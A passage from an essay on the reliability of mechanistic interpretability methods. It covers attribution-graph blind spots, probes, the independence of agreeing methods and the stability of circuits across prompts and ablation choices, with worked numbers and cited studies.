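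The two accounts give different results if an experimenter removes the second MLP's output. In the real model, the third MLP then adds only 1 and the fourth only 2, so the total falls to 4. The graph predicts 8 − 1 = 7. The test distinguishes the accounts only if the later MLPs are free to respond. Constrained patching over all four layers would hold those MLPs at their recorded outputs, and the total would fall to 7 whichever account was right. A direct edge in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes only one step.

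### Strong weights between unrelated features

Some false routes come from chance overlap between features, the interference described earlier. In a stream with 768 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.036 in absolute value. But among a million random directions, the one that overlaps most with a given feature would have an inner product of about 0.18 with it. Real features aren't random, but with so many candidates, some accidental overlaps will still be large.

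The problem is smaller on a single prompt, where only about a hundred features are active at each token position and most accidental connections contribute nothing. If two overlapping features fire together, the source does add to the target's input, and an ablation will confirm this. But that doesn't show that the connection serves a purpose. To test that, one would have to remove the connection across many texts and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

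### Routes that never enter the graph

The largest omission in an attribution graph is the effect of features on attention patterns, because the method holds those patterns fixed. For an induction head, which predicts B after "A B … A", the graph can show that the head copies B but not why it attends to B.

One check is to run the same intervention twice, first with attention patterns frozen and then with them free to change. Any difference comes from routes through attention patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz used this comparison inside the network and found that most of the excess effect of DAS came through changes in attention.

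Finding the features responsible takes more work. Ameisen and colleagues point to the approach that Elhage and colleagues used, which is to study the QK part directly. A head's match score multiplies a query by a key, and both are linear in the residual stream once normalisation is fixed. The score therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

Here i indexes the features present at the attending position, and j indexes those at the attended position. A feature's activation is a, the vector it contributes is d, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Embeddings and errors add similar terms. In an induction head, a large term should pair "this token is A" with "the previous token was A". With a hundred features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, and softmax makes the attention weight depend on the scores at all other positions too.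 UNPACK, described earlier, does trace queries and keys, but between heads and neurons instead of features.

Graphs also leave out inhibition that keeps a feature completely off. Suppose feature D lowers the answer's logit when active, but receives 2 from the prompt and −3 from feature A, so its total input is −1 and it stays off. An edge's weight includes the source's activation, so D has no edge to the answer. The graph contains only active features, so A's edge to D is missing too. If A does nothing else, it looks irrelevant, although removing it would turn D on and lower the answer's logit. Ablating A and listing the features that become active would reveal the route.

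Error nodes also break chains, as in the earlier three-feature example, and they stand for a lot of computation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model without error nodes, it gave the same top token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. To see whether an error node depends on an earlier feature, one can ablate that feature and recompute both the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. If the gap between them changes, the error depends on the feature, and the graph lacks that connection. The test doesn't identify what the transcoder failed to learn.

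### Information that is present but not used

A researcher may also infer a route from what an activation contains, using a linear probe, which is a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds at every expected stage of a calculation, the researcher may conclude that the network performs those stages.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this inference with small 10-layer transformers that they trained on one arithmetic task. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook formula is

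answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Three models trained from different random starts averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen.

A probe's success can reflect the architecture and the way the inputs are encoded. At the token for D, probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in N/Bᴰ, both before and after rounding. These results fit a model that computes the formula step by step and then sends the result to the output. But probes also recovered these quantities to a substantial degree from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained one.

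Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions receive from the token for D by patching only the keys and values that those positions read from it. The replacements came from prompts that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the route carried N/Bᴰ, changing any of the three should change the answer.

| Input that differs in the other prompt | Original answer kept | Other prompt's answer given |
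|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries the digit position but no usable information about N or B, even though probes can recover quantities that depend on all three from the same token. The layers in which the model uses the route also support this conclusion. Blocking the output positions from attending to this token in layers 4 to 9 hardly affected accuracy, but blocking them in just the first two layers lowered it to 73%. A search for a smaller set of attention routes that could still do the task found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which meet only at the output. This smaller circuit kept 93.4% accuracy.

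Darade and Thorat's result rules out one specific route, in which the token for D passes on the intermediate result, N/Bᴰ. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still do something like the formula there.

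## Is agreement between routes, or between methods, independent evidence?

Evidence for a circuit can agree in three ways. Two routes may push the same output in the same direction, as when features for Michael Jordan raise the "basketball" logit both directly and through features for basketball. Two methods may identify the same route, as when path patching and UNPACK both showed that the S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries of the Name Mover Heads. A prediction based on one set of prompts or one model may also hold for another.

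The claim that routes agree is about the model, and it assumes that the graph showing the routes is correct. Agreement between methods is evidence about whether that graph is correct. If a prediction also holds in new settings, that shows how widely the claim applies. In each case, agreement is stronger evidence if the things that agree could have been wrong independently.

### Two routes in one graph

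In an attribution graph, every edge weight includes the source feature's activation and decoder vector, so a direct edge from A to C and the first edge of an indirect route from A through B share both. The two routes also depend on the same prompt, frozen attention patterns and transcoder dictionary. An error in any of these shared factors can affect both routes.

Suppose a model has one direction for "famous athlete" and another for "Chicago", and the two are nearly always active together. The athlete direction feeds C directly, and the Chicago direction feeds B, which feeds C. If the transcoder merges the two directions into one feature, A, the graph will show A raising C by two routes that agree. But neither direction has both routes, so the agreement comes from the transcoder's dictionary.

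Having the same sign is also an easy test to pass. If each route's sign were an independent coin toss, two routes would match half the time. Researchers tend to start from features that support the answer, which makes a match even more likely.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured an error that many edges in a graph share. Li studied sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features at each token, such as the 16 highest-scoring out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. An attribution graph predicts how the kept features in the next layer will change when an earlier one is removed, but it assumes the same features stay selected. On five public pairs of autoencoders, removing one feature changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases.

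On one pair for Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the features again after the predicted change cut the error to 0.121. Every edge into that layer relies on the frozen selection of features, so a direct and an indirect route can agree while both omit a feature that the intervention would switch on.

Part of this error comes from the autoencoder, not the model. When Li put the more accurate feature values back into the model, those values predicted its choice of verb form less accurately than the original graph did. The problem was also much smaller for a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score. In that pair, features that switched on or off made up 5% of the squared change, compared with 73% to 84% in the pairs that keep a fixed number of features.

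### Opposite signs, and separate tests

Routes with opposite signs don't refute a circuit, because models contain components that suppress an answer. In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads raise the logit for "Mary" directly but lower it through the Negative Name Mover Heads. A researcher who expected all routes to agree would reject a route that the model uses. An opposite sign counts against a claim only if the claim predicted the other sign for that route.

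A defender of agreement between routes can reply that each route can be tested separately. In the three-feature example, A adds 1 to C directly and 3 through B. An experimenter could remove A's direct input to C while holding B at its normal value, then restore the direct input and give B the value it has without A. If C falls by 1 in the first experiment and by 3 in the second, both routes are confirmed by tests that could have failed independently.

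This is a good reply because the experiments use the original model, so attention patterns can change and the later layers respond as they normally would. Reinforcing routes also appear in work that doesn't use transcoders. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the IOI circuit by decomposing attention heads and reported redundant paths in GPT-2.

However, both experiments still remove the same feature A, on the same prompt, and measure the same output. In the athlete and Chicago example, removing A removes both directions, so both routes would pass and nobody would notice that A is two things. Separate interventions can therefore show that both routes carry an effect without showing that the dictionary correctly represents what the routes have in common.

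### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test score reflects both the trait of interest and the method of measuring it. They distinguished reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between two very different ways. They said that independence is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between reliability and validity.

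Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. To check for both, Campbell and Fiske measured several traits by several methods, correlated every measure with every other, and looked for four things:

1. Different methods agree about the same trait well above chance.
2. This agreement is higher than the agreement between different traits measured by different methods.
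3. It is also higher than the agreement between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. When classmates rated each other for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, the four ratings correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But the classmates' ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test, and none of the four traits had a correlation above 0.16 between the two methods. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the ratings mostly reflected the method.

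Researchers have since used this approach on AI. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applied it to measures of how good an explanation is, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted it to 56 AI benchmarks.

For circuits, the "trait" is the circuit for one task. Suppose a researcher scores every edge in GPT-2 small with both edge attribution patching and edge patching, first for IOI and then for the task about the end year of a war. The invented correlations below show two possible results.

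| Scores compared | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Different tasks, different methods | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Different tasks, same method | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The two methods agree equally well about the same task in both cases. In case 1, they agree much less when one scores IOI and the other scores the year task, so their agreement is specific to the task. In case 2, they agree almost as well about different tasks. Both methods may be giving high scores to components that matter on nearly any prompt, and readers couldn't detect this if a paper reported only the 0.60.

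A correlation between tasks may also be high because the tasks use some of the same heads. The bottom row helps to separate this explanation from an effect of the method. In case 2, using the same method for both tasks raises the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70, probably because of the method itself. The remaining 0.55 could come from heads that both tasks use or from an assumption that both methods make. Distinguishing between these would require a pair of tasks known to use different components.

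### What a second positive result is worth

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a claim about a circuit has a 0.30 chance of being true before anyone tests it. A method gives a positive result with probability 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. After one positive result, the probability that the claim is true is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

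If a second method has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first method's, then two positive results give

(0.24 × 0.80) / (0.24 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.30) = 0.192 / 0.255 ≈ 0.75

Now suppose that the two methods have most of their assumptions in common. After a first positive result, the other method also gives one with probability 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. Two positive results then give

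(0.24 × 0.90) / (0.24 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.80) = 0.216 / 0.384 ≈ 0.56

The extra result raises the probability by only three percentage points. It multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, while an independent result multiplies them by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. It would take nine such dependent results to raise the odds as much as one independent result.

Two good methods will often agree because the claim is true, and this is no reason to distrust them. The concern is the 0.80 rate at which the second method repeats the first one's mistakes. If the second method always repeated both the first one's errors and its correct positives, a second positive result would add no evidence.

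A dependent method is still worth running because it might disagree. A negative result after the first positive would lower the probability from 0.53 to 0.36, so a near-repeat can count against a claim much more strongly than it can support it.

To estimate the 0.80 for real methods, researchers need models in which they already know that a claim is false. Tracr models and the planted pathways of Liu and Chen could both work. They could run two methods on routes that the model doesn't use and count how often the second method also accepts a route that the first wrongly accepted.

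### What pairs of methods have in common

*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study of the first image of the black hole M87*, describes how agreement can mislead. Evidence supports a claim only given auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that an instrument works. If two pieces of evidence rely on the same false assumption, that may be why they agree. For circuit methods, the main things to check for shared assumptions are the prompts, the output score, the dictionary and the baseline, meaning the values that an experimenter substitutes for the normal ones.

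| Pair | Usually in common | Main difference | Example of an error that both can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and patching | Prompts, output score, baseline | Gradients assume a straight-line response | Missing two redundant routes |
| Graph and steering of the same features | Prompt, dictionary | Steering runs the original model | Treating a merged feature as one thing |
| Weights and activations | Model, choice of nodes | Weights don't depend on the prompt | Treating several units as one |
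| Two separately trained dictionaries | Model, training text, training method | Random starting point | Missing features that the training method discourages |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of patching, so agreement between the two is mainly evidence that the estimate is accurate. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is closer to reliability than to validity. The agreement is still useful, because circuit methods can lack even reliability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tried thousands of defensible settings of one tool on IOI, and the resulting claim differed in 73.2% of pairs of settings.

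Two methods can also agree on a finding because the baseline they share produced it. In a test on subject-verb agreement, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that a circuit from Pythia-410M did slightly better (by 0.019) on words of the same frequency as those used to find it than on other words, when the baseline was activations from other prompts. When the baseline was zeros, the advantage was 0.002. A researcher who confirmed a gradient result by patching with the same baseline would not see that the result depended on the baseline.

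**Graphs and steering.** Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value and watching what the model does. The Python library *circuit-tracer* both computes attribution graphs and steers the same transcoder features, so the graph and the check depend on one dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effects. This is evidence about the model, because the original model could have responded differently, but it isn't evidence that the features are the right units. Patching in whole activations from another prompt would be a more independent check, because it doesn't use the dictionary.

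**Weights and activations** have different weaknesses. An odd choice of prompts can't distort the weights, but some strong weights belong to connections that the model never uses. Activations show what happens on real text, but two components can be active together without being connected. Because the weaknesses differ, agreement between weights and activations on a route is more informative than agreement within either of the two pairs above. Much of that advantage disappears if the nodes are transcoder features, because the virtual weights and the activations then come from the same dictionary.

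Training a second dictionary from a different random start tests whether a feature depends on chance, but only if the starts differ. The archetypal sparse autoencoder, designed to make dictionaries more stable, seemed to learn almost the same features every time. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the two runs began from identical dictionaries, so the comparison did not test whether they would converge from different starts.

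*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained dictionaries from different starts and found a large group of features that reappeared between runs and a smaller group that did not. As a control, it also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, where the share of stable features collapsed. This shows that the training method doesn't produce stable features from just any network. The study also found that features can have plausible explanations even when they don't reappear, so checking whether a feature is stable takes a second run, even if its label is convincing.

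A stable feature may still be the wrong unit. Two dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty could both merge "famous athlete" and "Chicago" into one feature because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a stronger test. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

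Dictionaries can also disagree less than they appear to. When Li transferred graphs between autoencoders with different random starts, much of each graph was lost if the receiving autoencoder kept only its own selected features. The lost part was on features that had scored just below the selection cutoff, so both dictionaries may contain much the same route.

Agreement can also result from the procedure when researchers use one method to choose candidates and another to confirm them. If attribution patching picks 20 heads and activation patching then confirms 18 of them, we still don't know which heads attribution patching missed. An unsigned website, Mechanistic Validity, calls this "pipeline convergence". To avoid it, researchers have to search the whole model with each method separately.

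### When many circuits pass the same test

Two methods can disagree about a circuit without either being wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits with different structures can support the same task in a language model, so each method could find a different one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that many explanations can fit even a tiny network perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm.

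A perfect score therefore doesn't show which of the 85 circuits the network actually uses. Two methods that chose at random from the 85 would pick the same one only about once in 85 attempts, so agreement between methods is unlikely to be a coincidence. They might agree because both found the network's mechanism, or because both have the same bias, such as removing every connection that isn't needed for a good score. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria instead of one.

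### Predictions on new prompts and in other models

Testing a circuit on new prompts can reveal errors that two methods would both make on the old ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits across versions of a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to link entities in a prompt. On one version, the circuit found there had a faithfulness of 93%, but a circuit from another version reached only 39%. In the opposite direction, faithfulness fell only from 108% to 96%. A researcher who tested only one direction could have concluded that the circuit carries over or that it doesn't, depending on the direction.

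Testing on new prompts can't reveal mistakes that come from the method or the dictionary, because both stay the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the graphs for 100 prompts about each of several concepts. The graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features that appeared more often than random features did, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ruling out features that appear for any concept would also require looking for the same core in graphs for other concepts, which is Campbell and Fiske's test for discriminant validity.

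A second model is a harder test because its weights are different. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for matching "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in models with different random initializations and sizes. The search was fairly successful, but the paper treats this as the easiest case because the heads are simple and the models had the same architecture and training data. It argues that matching components must at least do the same thing, but don't have to be in the same place.

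Replicating a result in a second model doesn't help if the method would give a positive result in any model. Makelov and colleagues got a stronger result from an MLP after they randomised its weights, so a method like theirs could appear to succeed in many models. Running the method on a model that can't do the task would show whether it has this problem.

### Do circuit papers state their assumptions?

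It's easier to tell whether two methods are independent if researchers state what each method assumes. Lin and Liu (May 2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims about a model should list their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to establish the claim. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant route, that the tested components account for all the routes, and that the output score captures the behaviour. Work with sparse autoencoders assumes that the dictionary has found the model's own features and not just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

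Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods:

| What they looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section that lists identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show the causal claim to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A score, such as faithfulness, used in place of stated assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Only two papers, one by Makelov and colleagues and a study of probing by Canby and colleagues, clearly separated scores from assumptions. Both set out to criticise existing methods.

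Lin and Liu's audit provides useful examples but is weak as a measurement. They picked the ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, and they say the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Some of the coding is also debatable. They record no test that could have falsified Wang and colleagues' claim, but the completeness test on the IOI circuit could have failed and partly did, and it tested one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's own list.

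In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. However, they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. They gave the same code for disclosure of assumptions on only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers as relying on a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements.

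One objection is that interpretability is a kind of engineering, so its methods only need to work. Lin and Liu answer that researchers with this view can avoid causal language. A stronger reply, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would fit the same success but not carry over to the real goal. Lin and Liu accept that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, so they want each list to come with a test or a statement of what result would count against the claim.

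*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a more practical checklist that includes new data, comparisons with a null baseline, and repeated runs with different random seeds. Its auditing tool assessed a toy explanation of the IOI circuit, which met most of the criteria but had no check on different random starts or on ties during pruning. A tie occurs when a search that removes components one at a time could equally well remove either of two components. Two methods that break the tie in the same way will then agree on a circuit for a reason unrelated to the model.

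## How stable are circuits when the method, the data or the comparison changes?

Suppose a researcher searches for a circuit on two sets of prompts for the same task and gets two circuits that share only half of their edges. The model may process the two sets differently, or the search may have chosen differently among edges with nearly equal scores, even though the computation is the same. The amount of overlap isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and it is also easy to misread.

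### Overlap and chance

Most studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one circuit contains edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another contains edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct edges, so their Jaccard index (J) is 0.33. Identical circuits score 1. The index ignores containment, so a 50-edge circuit that lies inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

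Whether 0.33 is a lot depends on how large the circuits are. If two circuits each keep a random fraction f of the model's edges, they share about f² of all edges and together cover 2f − f². Chance alone therefore gives about

J = f / (2 − f)

If two circuits are chosen at random, their expected overlap (the edges in both divided by the edges in either) is 0.33 when each keeps half of the model's edges and 0.026 when each keeps 5%. An overlap of 0.33 would therefore be no better than chance for the larger circuits, but 13 times the chance level for the smaller ones.

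Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that a comparison without a baseline can be badly misleading. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared a dense model with a sparse one, in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. They took the ten highest-scoring items, attention heads or groups of similar connections, from each model's extracted circuits and averaged the overlap between the two models' items over 16 matched cases where both models succeeded and 16 near misses.

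| What they compared | Successes | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Heads, ties broken in a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The groups of connections overlapped hardly more than groups made by drawing connections at random in proportion to their scores. The groups of heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads were tied on score, and the fixed rule picked tied heads in the order the program listed them.

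The way ties are broken can change J even when the models stay the same. Suppose each model has two clear top heads, which differ between the models, followed by the same 100 tied heads. If a fixed order decides the ties, the same eight heads fill the rest of the top ten in both models, so J = 8/12 = 0.67. If we instead pick the eight at random, separately for each model, the models share 0.64 heads on average and J falls to about 0.03.

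A high overlap can also be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted connection groups twice from the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, which looks like a very stable result. But at 75% sparsity, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. (The two extractions did agree better than chance on how they ranked the groups.)

The low overlap between the dense and sparse models may reflect a real difference in the connections they use rather than a fault in the method. Overlap was also above the baseline at the other sparsity levels. But the comparison shows that matching top heads are not enough to conclude that these two models share a circuit.

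### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that a circuit's faithfulness score also changes with how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. In the same year, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for preservation (the circuit alone does what the model does), localisation (removing the circuit removes the behaviour) and minimality (the circuit has no unnecessary parts). Many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

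The choice between ablating individual edges and ablating a component's entire output matters more than most ablation choices. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. In an edge-level evaluation, C receives A's corrupted output. In a source-level evaluation, A sends its clean output everywhere, including to C, because it has at least one edge in the circuit.

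Most circuit studies use source-level evaluation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over edge-level evaluation. The extra accuracy comes from edges that the circuit supposedly leaves out. A source-level score is therefore evidence about a set of components, and claims about the connections between them require an edge-level score.

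### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues found their 85 perfect circuits for XOR in a tiny network. In another 2025 paper, they treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation and tested EAP-IG on language models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when Méloux and colleagues only paraphrased the prompts. The circuits also depend on the search settings.

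*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences mean that the model is computing something different. The experiments used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and sequences of unrelated words. Each sequence had five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to output the target. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence came from a single frequency band, and the bands ranged from fairly rare to very common. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. The task is the same whether the words are rare or common, and every model except the smallest solved it at least 92.9% of the time in every band.

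The team ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits. The chance column below comes from the formula above.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
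| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap is statistically reliable in all five models. But the gap is tiny compared with the differences between repeated searches. In the 1.4B model, two circuits from the same band share only a little over half of their edges. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model has special circuitry for rare words.

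The overlap in the table falls as models grow, but this doesn't show that circuits become less stable. The larger models' circuits are a smaller part of the whole, so chance overlap is lower too. Same-band overlap rises from about 4 times chance in the smallest model to about 27 times chance in the largest.

The team tested for specialisation directly by adding the edges that ACDC found in only one band to the edges it found in every condition. The extra edges showed little sign of specialisation, because their average gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own band. Only 1% to 2% of the extra edges appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to every condition. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

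The extra edges did help their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. As with the subject-verb circuit discussed earlier, this advantage shrank under zero ablation, here to 0.012 or less. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance on the task, which makes any difference harder to see.

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. The original tests also found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing, although the tests could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy. They also couldn't detect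 specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a head.

Individual circuits transferred less well than the shared edges. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The team attributes this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. The pattern did not recur on subject-verb agreement. The evidence that function persists is therefore better for the shared edges than for any single circuit ACDC returns.

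### One circuit for several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite mistake and return one circuit for two different computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* deliberately caused this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In entity binding, a model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains.

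One study ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches a model with all of its components corrupted.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

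The addition circuit cannot do entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit cannot do addition, but the mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the single-task circuits. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. One could not tell from its high faithfulness that it combined two mechanisms.

To see whether this happens within a single task, the team wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI. The variants differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, for example by naming three people instead of two. The team then tested each variant's circuit on other variants, covering 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

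The seven pairs that failed in both directions, four from IOI and three from entity binding, are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Edge overlap would have been a poor way to find them. Their median Jaccard index was 0.45, so the two circuits in a pair still shared about 62% of their edges. The index was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

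To address this, the team groups prompts by which edges matter for each one, then searches for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs, the grouping put most examples of the two variants into different groups, and for four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The team treats the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because the grouping relies on the same attribution scores as the circuit search.

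The two papers changed different things, which may be why one seems to find the same mechanism in many circuits and the other many mechanisms in one circuit. Changing word frequency leaves the structure of the copying task alone, but a third person in an IOI prompt may require extra steps.

The two papers also use different standards for transfer. The second counts any drop larger than sampling noise as a failure, even if the circuit still works fairly well. By that standard, the 1.4B model's circuits for rare and common words would probably count as transferring in only one direction. The two results are therefore compatible, since neither structural differences nor a single faithful circuit can prove whether the model uses one mechanism or several.

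### Circuits that are consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit for a task should be consistent, so that much the same parts matter on each prompt, and specific, so that ablating it harms its own task more than others. Li and Subramani tested both properties on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits.

The task's circuit consisted of the parts whose attribution scores were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The scores came from two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

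| Parts | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with the average loss when another task's circuit is removed. With EAP-IG, removing the heads and MLP blocks in, for example, the addition circuit typically lowers accuracy on addition about as much as removing those in another task's circuit. The circuits are consistent mainly because they contain the same general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks.

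Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, except for the IOI circuit, whose ablation made no difference to IOI accuracy. But few of the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

These results also allow one of Campbell and Fiske's checks. Applied to circuits, it requires those found by two methods for the same task to overlap more than those found by one method for different tasks. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both figures are well above the roughly 0.05 expected from random tenths of the model, but the circuits fail the check, so the method affects their contents more than the task does.

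Neuron circuits pass the same check. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.16, while circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for two tasks from the same benchmark. The 0.16 overlap is therefore better evidence that the methods have found something about the task, even though it is the lower number.

Li and Subramani also mention that the overlap between tasks may well exist because models reuse general machinery. In that case, the overlap is a real fact about the model and the shared components are worth studying in their own right, but a list of them doesn't explain how the model does addition or IOI in particular.

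### What known answers add

In the studies so far, nobody knew the correct circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) is meant to help by giving researchers standard tasks and scores for comparing methods that locate circuits. EAP-IG performs best on average among these methods.

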